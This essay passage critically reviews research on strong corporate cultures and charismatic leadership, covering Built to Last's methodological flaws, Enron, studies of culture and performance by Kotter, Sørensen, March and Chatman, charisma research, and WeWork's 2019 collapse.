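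Collins offers more numbers for retention than for his other premises, but they cover chief executives, not ordinary employees. In more than 1,700 years of combined history, his admired companies hired an outsider as chief executive only four times, and the less successful companies he compared them with were six times more likely to do so. He takes this as evidence that companies benefit from developing their own managers, who understand the core values "on a gut level". But it seems at least as likely that the admired companies promoted insiders mainly because they were successful, since boards usually look outside when a company is in trouble.

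### The design of *Built to Last*

Over six years, Collins and Porras studied 18 admired companies, including Disney, Merck, Hewlett-Packard and Wal-Mart, which were nearly 100 years old on average. They matched each with a "comparison company" that had started with similar chances and done less well. They paired Motorola with Zenith, for example, and 3M with the abrasives maker Norton. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the admired company had the stronger core ideology, meaning values and a purpose beyond making money. The admired companies' stocks had, on average, performed 15 times better than the market since 1926.

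This was an improvement on *In Search of Excellence*, which had no such comparison group. The 15-fold figure works out at a little over 4% a year better than the market over the 65 years to 1990, which is less startling but still a lot.

The first objection is that people describe a company's culture differently once they know how well it has done. In 1975 Barry Staw had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Members of groups told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, more motivated and more open to change. Phil Rosenzweig, of the Swiss business school IMD, based his criticism of business bestsellers in *The Halo Effect* (2007) on this effect. Collins and Porras drew heavily on press articles, books and company documents, many written by people who already knew which companies were doing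 well.

Norton may be an example of this. Collins quotes one of its research scientists, who recalled that people were free to pursue any project "as long as it was round and had a hole in it". Because Norton lost to 3M, the remark sounds like evidence of a stifling culture. Had Norton won, it could have illustrated an admirable focus on grinding wheels. Collins's advice to embrace both continuity and change, and both discipline and craziness, makes the problem worse, because almost any successful company will appear to have followed it.

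The sample also contains no failures. Collins and Porras started from companies that had already lasted and thrived, and even the comparison companies had survived long enough to be studied. Suppose that 100 fervent companies and 100 ordinary ones start at the same time. Ten of the fervent ones become famous and 80 go bankrupt, while five of the ordinary ones become famous and 40 go bankrupt. A researcher who studies the 15 famous companies will find that two-thirds of them are fervent and will recommend fervor, which in this example doubles the risk of bankruptcy. Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this. To find out, researchers would have to choose young companies by their culture and follow them over time, rather than start with the winners.

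The companies' later returns come closest to such a test. Rosenzweig calculated that fewer than half of the admired companies he could track beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in the years after the study period ended. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the gap in profits and stock returns between the two groups shrank to almost nothing. In 1995 Collins praised Motorola for its "unbroken string" of home-grown leaders. Motorola hired a chief executive from outside in 2004, after losing its lead in mobile phones, and split in two in 2011.

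Collins, who later wrote a book about how great companies decline, could fairly reply that a company's decline after it gives up good habits does not show that the habits were bad. But this defense needs evidence other than a falling share price that the company gave up its ideology. *Built to Last* gives managers a reasonable hypothesis about culture but little evidence that a cult-like culture causes success. Statistical studies that measure culture and then track performance can test the hypothesis better.

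### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, had all four of Collins and Porras's features and went bankrupt in 2001. Shortly before, its stock market value was about $70 billion, and its leaders had said they intended to make it the world's leading company.

Enron's recruiters brought candidates to Houston for "Super Saturdays", where each had eight 50-minute interviews with a single ten-minute break. Those who got through were constantly told that they were the brightest and best in the world. In 1997 an advertising agency interviewed staff and concluded that Enron was a company of "believers", who had intense faith in the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and in Jeffrey Skilling, who later became chief executive. Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, and the journalist Mimi Swartz wrote that anyone who said "numbers" instead of the approved word "metrics" risked being called a "loser". Brian Cruver,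 another former employee, recalled arriving in a green shirt to find a dozen men all wearing the same blue one.

Enron also had the features that critics add. Lay and Skilling cultivated reputations as revolutionaries. A committee graded every employee twice a year and put about 15% in the bottom group, who had until the next review to improve. In principle this resembles the prescribed turnover that Chatman cites at General Electric and Cisco, but Enron's grading was subjective, and managers could use it to reward loyalty and get rid of critics. When Watkins warned Lay about the company's accounts, Lay asked Enron's lawyers within days whether there were grounds for firing her.

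Enron was unlike a cult in that it paid its employees very well, while cult members usually give their money away. But the employees' eventual losses were more cult-like. Most lost their retirement savings and got $4,000 in severance, while top managers collected generous retention bonuses.

Like the admiring accounts in *Built to Last*, these are weakened by hindsight. Watkins and Cruver published after the collapse, when any odd detail looked like a sign of trouble, and if Enron had prospered the blue shirts might have passed for team spirit. But some of the evidence is older. In a 1995 survey, many employees were uncomfortable about "telling it like it is at Enron", and *The Economist* likened the company to an evangelical cult in June 2000, when the business press still mostly praised it. Enron's collapse had many causes, including accounting fraud and lax auditors, so it does not prove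 that a cult-like culture ruins companies. But it does show that a company can have the features Collins and Porras recommended, hire very able people and still fail completely. Their method could not have picked out such a company, because it selected companies that had lasted.

### The same practices with a true and a false mission

Two hypothetical companies are each trying to build a sensor that predicts earthquakes a day in advance. Both believe they have found a faint signal in the rock that comes before large quakes. Both hire only people who believe in the signal, teach newcomers the story of its discovery, have employees work eighty hours a week and push out anyone who doubts the signal. Their founders are equally sincere, and the companies differ only in that one has found a real signal and the other has mistaken noise for one.

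The two companies are equally cult-like on each of the four accounts, because the accounts describe how a group produces and protects its beliefs. Showing that the first company is cult-like does not show that earthquakes are unpredictable. The company also cannot rebut the charge by showing that its signal is real, because it still took people's evenings and punished them for asking questions.

An outsider also learns almost nothing from the employees' conviction. Suppose 95% of the staff at each company say the signal is real. If these practices would produce 95% agreement whether or not the signal is real, hearing about the agreement should not change anyone's estimate. The employees' belief would be stronger evidence if they could doubt the signal and keep their jobs, since some of them would then have looked for errors and failed to find any.

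Where results come quickly, it seems the two companies would not stay alike for long. If the signal is real, predictions start to come true and the company has less need to silence anybody, so punishing doubt should count as some evidence against its belief. But large earthquakes are rare, and both companies might go decades without a clear test. Leaders who are right also don't know it for certain, and may fear doubters as much as leaders who are wrong.

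Even a company with a true mission can't safely punish doubt. The first company is right that the signal exists, but it could still put its sensors in the wrong places or set the alarm threshold so low that false alarms make a city evacuate every month. The engineer most likely to notice these mistakes may well be one who was never quite sure about the signal, and the company has already pushed her out.

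## Strong cultures, steady results and failure to adapt

Collins and Porras studied companies that were already successful. John Kotter and James Heskett of Harvard Business School studied a broad group of large companies, including some that were doing badly, to see whether those with stronger cultures did better. Kirkus Reviews praised their 1992 book, *Corporate Culture and Performance*, for relying on evidence from more than 200 leading companies in 22 industries over 11 years instead of anecdotes.

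To measure the strength of a company's culture, Kotter and Heskett asked managers at rival firms the three questions described earlier, about style, creed and long-standing policies. They compared the scores with growth in net income and stock price, and with return on invested capital, the profit a company makes on the money its owners and lenders have put in.

Companies with higher scores did better on average, but the relationship was modest. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the authors found strong cultures among both good and bad performers, and at first thought there might be no relationship. They eventually decided that good performers had cultures that could adapt. Simon & Schuster adds in its summary of the book that some strong cultures were arrogant, inward-looking and bureaucratic, and that even a culture well suited to a company's current strategy will not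 keep it ahead for long unless it helps the company respond to new markets and competitors.

The book's most quoted numbers come from a smaller comparison. Revenue grew by an average of 682% over the 11 years at twelve companies whose cultures Kotter and Heskett thought healthy, and by 166% at twenty others. Stock prices rose 901% in the first group and 74% in the second. The modest relationship in the full sample is better evidence, because Kotter and Heskett already knew how the companies in the smaller comparison had performed when they judged their cultures. *Built to Last* has the same weakness.

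### Competitive markets

Ronald Burt, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, reanalyzed the ratings with colleagues in 1994 and found that a strong culture helps only where competition is intense. An article from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, illustrates this with two imaginary consultants. One studies ten beverage companies and finds no benefit from a strong culture, while the other studies ten apparel companies, which face much more competition, and finds a clear benefit. Competition presumably matters because a strong culture saves money on supervision and gets people to work harder, which helps companies with thin margins most.

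The number of companies in a market is a poor measure of how competitive it is. Profits in American real estate are high because local brokers dominate their areas and depend on personal referrals, although even the largest firms handle only a small share of sales. Burt therefore also looked at whether companies earned more than expected from the visible structure of their market.

A market can be competitive without changing quickly. Burt expected a strong culture to help most in markets that resemble those for coal or corn, where many sellers offer much the same thing. He thought culture was irrelevant to performance in complex, dynamic markets, and he advised companies buying a firm in such a market that they could integrate it without worrying about losing its culture.

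### Sørensen's test of reliability

Two companies can have the same average return but differ in how steadily they earn it. For example, returns of 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10% over five years and returns of 4, 16, 8, 14 and 8% both average 10%, but their standard deviations, which measure how far results typically stray from the average, are about 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. The steadier company can borrow more cheaply and is less likely to run out of money in a bad year.

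In a 2002 article, Jesper Sørensen predicted that strong cultures would make results less variable, because employees who agree on the company's goals know what to do and are more motivated to do it. He also expected this benefit to shrink in volatile industries, since a company that is very good at working consistently may find it harder to change how it works.

Sørensen used Kotter and Heskett's culture ratings to study how much companies' return on invested capital and operating cash flow varied. He calculated operating cash flow as annual sales minus the cost of goods sold, selling and administrative expenses, and the change in inventory. Strong-culture companies had more reliable results in relatively stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones.

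Later writers have sometimes made Sørensen's finding sound worse for strong cultures than it is. Chatman and colleagues describe him as finding that strong-culture firms had less reliable and ultimately weaker results in turbulent conditions. In his own summary, Sørensen says only that the reliability benefit disappears. On that reading, a company in a volatile industry gets no extra steadiness from its strong culture, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than its rivals.

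The question about long-standing policies also makes the finding about stable industries less secure. A company with erratic profits is likely to replace its chief executive and drop its old policies, and rivals would then give it a low score for culture. So steady profits could produce a reputation for a strong culture, instead of the other way around.

### March's slow learners

Sørensen's explanation draws on a 1991 article by James March, an organization theorist at Stanford. March distinguished exploitation, using and refining what an organization already knows, from exploration, looking for what it doesn't know. For example, a bakery exploits when it shortens its baking time and explores when it tries an unfamiliar grain. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to do too much of it and may become very good at making something customers no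 longer want.

March showed how shared beliefs contribute to this with a computer simulation. Its world consists of a list of facts, each either true or false. Every member of the organization starts with a random opinion about each fact (right, wrong or none), and the organization has a set of official beliefs, which he called its code and which starts out blank. Two things then happen in every round:

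- Members who disagree with the code on some point adopt its view with a fixed probability, which represents how fast the organization socializes people.
- The code moves toward the majority view of the members who currently know more than it does.

Nobody in the model can check the facts directly, so the organization can learn only from members who happen to be right. Once everyone agrees with the code, learning stops. If members adopt the official beliefs quickly, everyone agrees while the code still has many mistakes, and those mistakes become permanent. If members learn slowly, the ones who are right keep their own beliefs long enough for the organization to learn from them. March found that organizations of slow learners generally ended up knowing more. In mixed organizations, the slow learners improved the code, but the fast learners got more of the benefit.

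A calculation much cruder than March's model shows how much the speed matters. Suppose a company officially believes that customers will never buy its product online, and 20 of its 100 employees know this is wrong. Management will review the question in six months. If each of the 20 has a 50% chance every month of adopting the official view, an average of 0.3 of them will still disagree at the review, and there is a 73% chance that none will. If the monthly chance is 10%, an average of about 11 will still disagree.

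The fast company is much easier to run in the meantime. After three months, two or three of its employees still object, compared with about 15 at the slow one. If the official belief had been right, the fast company would have been better off, because its employees would have stopped wasting time on a bad idea. In a stable industry, official beliefs have been tested for years and are usually right, so fast learning does little harm. When the industry changes, beliefs that used to be right become wrong, and the company needs the objectors it has already persuaded.

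March also let the facts change during the simulation. When everyone in an organization agreed with the code, its knowledge got steadily worse. Replacing some members with newcomers helped, even though the newcomers knew less on average, because some of what they knew was new to the organization. But March's newcomers had random opinions, and a company that hires only people who already share its beliefs would benefit much less from turnover.

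In real companies, unlike in the simulation, employees can see for themselves that customers are leaving, so errors need not be permanent. Disagreement also does no harm in the model, while a real company whose staff cannot agree may fail to ship anything. March's result is therefore a reason to expect fast agreement to have a drawback, but it gives little indication of how large.

### High-technology companies from 2009 to 2012

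Chatman and colleagues thought that a company whose employees agreed on a norm of experimenting could stay coordinated and still change. They tested this on large American computer hardware, software and internet companies, where technology changes fast.

In the fall of 2009 the researchers asked alumni of three West Coast business schools to describe the companies where they worked. Each person sorted 54 short statements, such as "being precise" and "fast moving", into nine piles, from the least to the most characteristic of the company, with only two statements allowed in each of the extreme piles. The researchers received 880 descriptions from 56 companies and tested their hypothesis on the 39 companies with enough reliable data.

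They measured consensus by how closely people from the same company agreed in ranking all 54 statements. They then grouped the statements statistically into six norms, one of which was adaptability. A company scored high on adaptability if its employees described it as innovative, fast-moving, and willing to take risks and experiment, and not as careful, predictable or rule-oriented. As a check, they found that companies with higher scores used more words such as "novel" and "innovate" in their annual reports, and increased their research spending more over the next three years.

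Finally, they compared culture in 2009 with net income, revenue and operating cash flow in 2012, adjusting for company size, the mix of hardware and software, and the same financial measure in 2009. Consensus was associated with better results where the norm of adaptability was intense. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, gives the approximate change in each result for a company whose consensus was one standard deviation higher.

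| Result in 2012 | Adaptability one standard deviation above average | Adaptability one standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| Revenue | +0.22 | −0.18 |
| Operating cash flow | +0.39 | −0.29 |

The changes are also in standard deviations. Chatman and colleagues say that consensus was associated with worse results where adaptability was low. By this rough calculation, that is true of revenue and cash flow, but consensus had almost no association with net income. The cash-flow result was only marginally statistically significant.

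The researchers were surprised that the companies with the lowest net income and revenue had an intense norm of adaptability but little consensus about anything else. People in these companies may have been trying to adapt in different directions at once. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found the most conflict in companies with high consensus and high adaptability, which were also the most successful. They suggest that people in those companies interpreted conflict the same way and so could use it, as Intel's engineers were supposed to.

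Better results might also make employees happier and more inclined to agree about their company. The researchers therefore tested whether financial results from 2006 to 2008 predicted culture in 2009. They did so in only one of nine tests. This makes reverse causation less likely, but the researchers acknowledge that something they did not measure, such as a good chief executive, could have improved both the culture and the later results.

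### Agreement and present profits

A larger study, *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance* (Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues, 2012), supports part of this. It used survey answers from 88,879 people in 137 public companies. The study measured consistency by asking employees whether their company has shared values, reaches agreement and coordinates well, so the results reflect perceived agreement. Consistent companies that were also adaptable had faster sales growth and a higher stock market value relative to the book value of their assets.

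The pattern reversed for return on assets, which consistency helped less in companies that were strong on adaptability, clear mission or employee involvement in decisions. A possible explanation is that return on assets reflects how efficiently a company does its current work, while its stock price also reflects what investors expect it to do later. If so, a company with agreement but little adaptability may look good in its current accounts but have worse prospects. The lead author worked for the consulting firm that sells the survey, so her employer had an interest in a finding that culture matters.

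*Set in Stone*, a 2026 conference paper, summarizes an economic theory that conflicts with Sørensen's. In this theory, contracts can't cover every situation, so shared beliefs are most useful to employees when something unplanned happens, such as the arrival of COVID-19. Kai Li and colleagues found some support for this in *The Role of Corporate Culture in Bad Times* (2021), which analyzed what executives at 2,894 American companies told investors in early 2020. Companies with strong cultures did better in those months than companies without them.

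These findings may be compatible. A pandemic is a sudden shock, and a company whose people trust one another can respond to it quickly without giving up any central belief. Agreement is more dangerous when an industry changes slowly in a way that makes a central belief false, as when customers gradually stop wanting the product. Li and colleagues also counted innovation among the values that made up a strong culture, so some of what they measured was closer to adaptability than to agreement.

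### Who rated the cultures, and which companies

Kotter and Heskett's ratings, which Burt and Sørensen also used, came from outsiders. Chatman and colleagues point out that people who share a norm of experimenting may look disorganized from outside, so a rival could easily mistake an intense culture for a weak one. Rivals may also have been influenced by how well a company was doing, as the groups in Staw's experiment were. Chatman's raters were insiders, but 70% had MBAs, and an engineer or a warehouse worker might have described the same company differently.

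Most of the companies were also large and publicly traded. Chatman and colleagues studied famous technology firms over three unusual years after a financial crisis. The samples leave out start-ups and companies that failed while they were small, a limitation these studies share with *Built to Last*.

Newer measures can cover many more companies. Marchetti and Puranam, in *Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare*, used descriptions that 2.9 million people had posted on the employee review site Glassdoor about some 95,000 American firms. They estimated how much attention each person gave to each element of the firm's culture, such as speed or teamwork. They then calculated cross-entropy, which is low when people concentrate on the same few elements and high when they concentrate on different ones. If two employees both give 90% of their attention to speed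 and 10% to teamwork, the cross-entropy is about 0.5 bits. If one of them instead gives 90% to teamwork and 10% to speed, it rises to 3 bits. If both divide their attention equally, it is 1 bit, because they agree but emphasize neither element. The measure reflects both agreement and emphasis, but people who review their employers may not be typical of their colleagues.

### Proclaimed and perceived integrity

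Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied whether a company's stated values matter. They compared the values that large companies advertised on their websites with employees' views of their managers in Great Place to Work Institute surveys, including whether managers were honest and whether their actions matched their words. According to the abstract in Chicago Booth's *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, proclaimed values "appear irrelevant" to performance, but companies performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. *The Close Relationship Between Management Practices and Corporate Culture* (Thompson, Sull and Kang, 2020) describes this better performance as higher profit per dollar of sales and a higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

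It makes sense that proclaimed values predict nothing, since almost any company can put "integrity" on its website, and a dishonest one has more reason to. Employees learn more from whether managers keep their promises, because doing so takes sacrifice. But promises are easier to keep when a company is doing well. Digital's employees had good reason to trust managers who avoided layoffs, until losses made layoffs unavoidable. Some of the link between trust and profit must therefore come from profit making trust easier to earn.

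Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity than private ones, and that the usual measures of corporate governance made little difference. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between public and private companies could explain the first result. Still, the findings give reason to doubt that a well-designed board will protect a company's values.

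### What to expect in a fast-changing industry

Suppose a company makes equipment that its industry redesigns every two or three years, and nearly all its employees agree about how to work. Sørensen's results suggest that this agreement will not make its profits steadier than its rivals'. Chatman's results suggest that agreement will help only if employees feel most strongly about trying new things, and may hurt if they feel most strongly about following procedure. If the company also hires people who already share its beliefs and persuades everyone else within months, March's model predicts that it will learn fast at first and then keep whatever mistaken beliefs remain.

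Steady results may also be worth less to this company than to an airline. March pointed out that when many rivals compete and only the best one profits, a company with average ability and very steady results will hardly ever come first. It would do better to take risks, even though they would usually fail. In such a market, a strong culture that made the company's results more predictable could reduce its chance of winning, even if the company never made a serious mistake.

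The company could also be highly adaptable in Chatman's sense without being open to doubt about its basic beliefs. None of the 11 statements in the adaptability measure is about whether employees can question the company's purpose, and an employee who called the company "careful" lowered its score. Chatman and colleagues measured only financial performance, which they acknowledge is just one kind. If the equipment injured people, the harm might not show up in three years of revenue.

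## Charismatic leaders and quasi-spiritual missions: WeWork

Studies of strong cultures measure how much employees agree but reveal little about whom they may be following. Collins and Porras advised companies not to depend on a revered leader, and critics of corporate cults consider such a leader a large part of the problem. WeWork had one in Adam Neumann, the co-founder who ran it. The company rented out desks in shared offices and said its mission was to elevate the world's consciousness. It lost more than four-fifths of its value within ten months in 2019, after investors looked closely at its finances and at Neumann.

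### Charisma, competence and popularity

In ordinary speech, charisma is a compelling presence or charm. According to an encyclopedia entry from the Swiss university EPFL, the word comes from the Greek for a gift of grace, and scholars reserve it for leadership that people see as extraordinary.

The German sociologist Max Weber brought the idea of charisma into social science early in the twentieth century. He wanted to know why people accept someone's orders as legitimate. They may accept the rules under which an official holds her post, or a tradition that makes the chief's son the next chief. They may also believe in the leader personally, and Weber called authority based on this belief charismatic. He applied the word to someone whom others treat as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities", in a passage quoted in Agility Visual's *Charismatic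 leaders are the movers and shakers of the world*.

Charisma in this sense exists only where followers recognize it, and the leader has to keep proving himself. Weber thought that a leader who kept failing, and above all one who brought his followers no benefit, would probably lose his authority, whereas an official who has a bad year keeps her office. If followers want the authority to outlast the leader, they have to turn it into rules, offices or inheritance, a process Weber called the routinization of charisma.

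Charisma differs from competence, which can go unnoticed, and from popularity, since people can like a colleague and still check his figures. Followers of a charismatic leader tend to stop checking. Steve Jobs of Apple and Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos both had this effect on people, though his products worked and her supposedly revolutionary blood test did not. When journalists call Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic charismatic, they are usually giving their impression of the man. Weber would have asked what his staff accept on his word alone.

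Success makes charisma harder to tell from competence. *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO*, in strategy+business, recalls the head of a dowdy regional company that had become a sought-after national stock, who said he had never been as stupid as people used to think and was not as smart as they thought now. The article suggests looking at whether a leader's benefits last for years after he leaves.

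### Charisma as a theory of management

In a 1977 chapter, the management scholar Robert House turned Weber's idea into a theory that researchers could test in ordinary organizations. According to Fanelli and Misangyi's (2006) account of the research that followed, charismatic leaders affect people mainly through identification. They display confidence, optimism, self-sacrifice and a willingness to take risks, and followers learn from them which traits and beliefs are admirable. If a founder sells her house to meet the payroll, for example, her employees may begin to see themselves as people who make sacrifices for the company. Followers also become more confident in their own abilities.

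A parallel line of research began with a 1978 book by the political scientist James MacGregor Burns. In 1985 the psychologist Bernard Bass adapted Burns's ideas for organizations as transformational leadership, the theory that Tourish and Pinnington compared to cults. Its four dimensions are charisma, an inspiring vision, individual consideration and intellectual stimulation, which means encouraging people to think about problems in new ways. Bass called ordinary bargaining with employees transactional leadership.

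Interest in charismatic and transformational leadership grew rapidly in the mid to late 1980s, according to Jay Conger's 1999 review, *Charismatic and Transformational Leadership*. In *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research*, van Knippenberg and Sitkin (2013) say this was mainly because researchers now had questionnaires to measure it, above all Bass's. They treat the two kinds of leadership as one concept because the measures overlap so much. Scores on Bass's questionnaire and its main rival, developed by Conger and Rabindra Kanungo, correlate at 0.88.

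### Evidence that charisma works

In 2004 Timothy Judge and Ronald Piccolo pooled 626 correlations from 87 sources and found an overall correlation of 0.44 between transformational leadership and desired outcomes such as satisfied and motivated followers. This corresponds to about 19% of the variation in those outcomes. The correlation for offering rewards in return for results was nearly as high, at 0.39, or about 15% of the variation.

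In much of this evidence, the same employees rate both their boss's style and the results, and someone who admires her boss will probably rate both highly. DeGroot, Kiker and Cross (2000) corrected for this in *A meta-analysis to review organizational outcomes related to charismatic leadership* and found a much weaker relationship between charisma and a leader's effectiveness than the published literature had suggested.

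Van Knippenberg and Sitkin found a deeper problem, which is that researchers since Weber and Burns have mostly defined charismatic leadership by its effects, such as inspiring people or instilling pride and trust. If a leader who fails to inspire anyone is by definition not charismatic, no study can show that charismatic leaders fail to inspire. Researchers also use questionnaires that count employees' pride in their leader as part of the leader's style, and then use that style to predict how satisfied employees are with the leader.

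The measures also barely separate charisma from other good qualities. In one study, charisma correlated at 0.71 with ethical leadership, which makes such questionnaires badly suited to finding bosses who are charismatic but unethical. Van Knippenberg and Sitkin recommended that researchers abandon the concept, and their criticism included their own earlier studies.

This criticism applies less to Weber's definition than to Bass's, because Weber used followers' belief to explain why they obey, without claiming that obedience would be good for them. Van Knippenberg and Sitkin accept research into why people see someone as charismatic, as long as researchers don't treat that perception as proof that the leader is effective.

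Another solution is to define charisma by what the leader does. *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) defines it as leader signaling that is based on values, symbolic and full of emotion. Researchers can then put these elements into a speech and measure how listeners behave. In *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2019), temporary workers prepared envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign after hearing either a standard speech or one with more charismatic elements. Those who heard the more charismatic speech prepared about 17% more envelopes, an effect comparable to that of performance pay.

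The published version, by Antonakis, D'Adda and colleagues (2021), also reports laboratory games in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared fund. Everyone does best if all contribute, but each player earns more by contributing less. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%, although the effect varied and seemed to depend on the social setting.

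These experiments are the best evidence that charisma has an effect. But the workers were stuffing envelopes for a hospital, a worthwhile task that someone else had chosen and that is hard to get badly wrong. A speech that makes people work 17% harder on a good project will do the same for a bad one. The University of Lausanne's *Charisma is a costly signal*, the summary of a lecture by Antonakis, describes charisma as a skill that is difficult to copy. Listeners may therefore learn something from it about a speaker's ability, but much less about whether she can price a fifteen-year lease.

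### The dark side of charisma

Jay Conger's *The Dark Side of Leadership* (1990) describes how the qualities that make a leader persuasive can lead a company into disaster. A leader who has staked his reputation on a vision of the future may come to treat his own wishes as facts about the market. He exaggerates to win people over, emphasizes encouraging anecdotes over discouraging figures, and eventually believes his own account. One of Conger's cases was Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, who spent heavily on an instant camera that at first sold far below his forecasts.

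People had a sensible reason to trust Land because he had been right before, which makes the problem hard to fix. A leader who had never successfully defied expert opinion would have trouble getting anyone to follow him beyond what the evidence supported.

Jane Howell and Bruce Avolio argued in 1992 that charisma can serve good or bad ends and that a leader's conduct shows which. Ethical charismatic leaders develop a vision partly from their followers' aspirations, learn from criticism and encourage people to question them. Unethical ones pursue a personal vision, censure opposing views and expect people to accept their decisions without question. The distinction is useful because employees can observe most of these behaviors. It is less helpful for judging sincere leaders who welcome criticism of their methods but never hear criticism of their mission.

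Too much charisma may also be a weakness in itself. Program on Negotiation's *Charismatic Leadership* describes a study by Jasmine Vergauwe and colleagues of about 800 business leaders and 7,500 of their superiors, peers and subordinates. They measured charisma with a personality test of how bold, colorful, mischievous and imaginative each leader was. Coworkers rated leaders with moderate scores as more effective than those with low or high scores, according to the American Psychological Association's *Charismatic leaders* (2017). Leaders with low scores lacked strategic ambition, while those with very high scores neglected day-to-day operations.

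The leaders' charisma scores came from their own test answers and the effectiveness ratings came from other people, which avoids one fault of the older studies. But the personality test was designed to detect traits that cause trouble in excess, so a decline in effectiveness at the highest charisma scores is less surprising than it sounds. The ratings are also opinions about leaders, not measurements of what their companies achieved.

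Program on Negotiation also reports the psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic's view that leaders become "addicted" to followers' unquestioning approval, and followers to the leader's charisma, until both distort reality. Dennis Tourish, who co-wrote the comparison between transformational leadership and cults, instead argues that ingratiation filters out the criticism leaders need, according to Roberts's (2016) review of his book *The Dark Side of Transformational Leadership*. People flatter those who control their careers, and the leader mistakes the flattery for accurate feedback.

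This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose there are four managers between a receptionist and the chief executive, and each passes on half the bad news he hears, because the rest seems minor or likely to annoy. About 6% of it reaches the chief executive, who could reasonably conclude from hearing so little criticism that there isn't much to criticize. The more his staff admire him, the more likely they are to assume that he already knows about the problems.

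Roberts cautions that Tourish uses "cult" as a loose analogy, and that it shouldn't be pressed further.

### Spiritual language at work

Some management scholars want leaders to meet spiritual needs deliberately. Fry (2003), in *Toward a theory of spiritual leadership*, argues that people need a sense of calling (that their life makes a difference) and a sense of membership (that others understand and appreciate them). Leaders supply the calling through a vision and the membership through a culture of "altruistic love". Fry expects this to make employees more committed and productive. He contrasts it with bureaucracies that run on fear, where people hide problems out of distrust.

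Love, like fear, can make it hard to report a problem. *‘The Prayer Factory’* (Tourish and Tourish, 2008) points out that in the literature on "spiritual" managers, influence flows from them to staff in need of enlightenment, and hardly ever in the other direction. It quotes two advocates who say that managers should consult staff on the mission without giving them "inappropriate expectations" of controlling the outcome. If the company's values are spiritual truths, an employee who objects to them seems to have a moral defect, rather than an ordinary disagreement like one over a sales target.

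Tourish and Tourish also doubt that a workplace can find values that are both universal and useful. Advocates have cited the spiritual values of Southwest Airlines, which are community, a sense of being part of a cause, empowerment, and emotion and humor. Almost any company could claim these, and employees could interpret them in very different ways. Managers then decide what the values mean, including whether layoffs are compatible with integrity. However, Tourish and Tourish argue from texts and give little evidence about how employees respond to such programs.

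Carolyn Chen, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent more than five years studying Silicon Valley for *Work Pray Code* (2022), interviewing engineers, executives, human-resources staff and the meditation teachers whom companies hire. Religion had mattered to many of the engineers before they moved there, but they stopped going to services, and work came to provide the belonging, identity and sense of purpose they had once found in their congregations. Their companies helped by feeding them, offering coaching and running mindfulness sessions, a form of care Chen calls "corporate maternalism".

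To sell Buddhist practices to companies, meditation teachers played down the Buddhism and stressed concentration and productivity. A practice that might have led an engineer to question her career ambitions instead helped her work longer.

Chen found few victims among the engineers she interviewed. They were often more fulfilled than before, and some said that work had made them better people. The harm fell mainly on the congregations, neighborhoods and civic groups that no longer had their time. Willmott argues that people need rival values to judge their employer's, and religion was one source of such values outside work. Chen's interviews can't establish how much the companies caused employees to leave religion, because Americans in many other occupations were also leaving in those years, and people who were already drifting away may have been more willing to move for work.

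### WeWork's mission

Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded WeWork in New York in 2010. The company took long leases on office buildings, refurbished them and rented desks and rooms to freelancers and companies, often by the month. Neumann described the product as community and said WeWork's members were part of a generation that wanted meaning from work as well as a salary.

In *Billion Dollar Loser* (2020), the journalist Reeves Wiedeman describes WeWork's staff as young and modestly paid, working very long hours and holding stock options they hoped would make them rich. The company held Monday evening meetings called "Thank God It's Monday", and management expected staff to attend an annual Summer Camp with music, alcohol and speeches. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that at one evening meeting in 2016, Neumann somberly explained that the company had just cut 7% of its staff. Trays of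 tequila shots then appeared, and Darryl McDaniels of the rap group Run-DMC performed.

These events resemble the presentational rituals at Digital, but with more alcohol. An employee who thought the layoffs were a bad sign had to say so in the middle of a party. But the parties are not evidence that employees believed in the mission, and some former employees remember the speeches with the same amusement as Kunda's engineers.

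WeWork also used this language in its financial reporting. When it borrowed money in 2018, it showed investors a measure called "community adjusted EBITDA", which left out marketing, administrative and other expenses that the business needed to run. The company lost $933 million in 2017, but by this measure it earned $233 million. Neumann accurately described how investors were valuing WeWork when he told *Forbes* in 2017 that its valuation had more to do with its energy and spirituality than with a multiple of its revenue.

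WeWork's mission to "elevate the world's consciousness" was also broad enough to cover any business. The company opened apartments and a school, and invested in a maker of wave pools. If its stated purpose had been renting desks, it would have had to justify the wave pool investment.

### The 2019 prospectus

In January 2019 the Japanese investor SoftBank put in more money at a valuation of $47 billion. On August 14 WeWork published the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, with a dedication to "the energy of we". It also had to disclose things that private investors had tolerated:

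- The company had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion.
- It owed $47 billion in future lease payments, while its customers had committed to pay about $4 billion.
- Neumann had borrowed from the company and owned stakes in buildings that it rented. A company he controlled had received $5.9 million in stock for the trademark "We", which he returned after criticism.
- His shares carried 20 votes each, and if he died or became incapacitated, his wife Rebekah would help to choose his successor.

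If a founder has 20 votes per share and everyone else has one, the founder can outvote all other shareholders with just under 5% of the shares. At three votes per share, the figure WeWork eventually adopted for Neumann, he would need more than 25%.

Weber thought that charismatic authority lasts only as long as people believe in the leader. Neumann's shares turned that belief into legal control, which he would keep even if people stopped believing in him. In September bankers found that investors might value the company at $10–12 billion, and on September 24 he stepped down as chief executive. He had the votes to resist, but WeWork was running out of cash and the people who could supply it no longer trusted him. The company abandoned the share sale a few days later.

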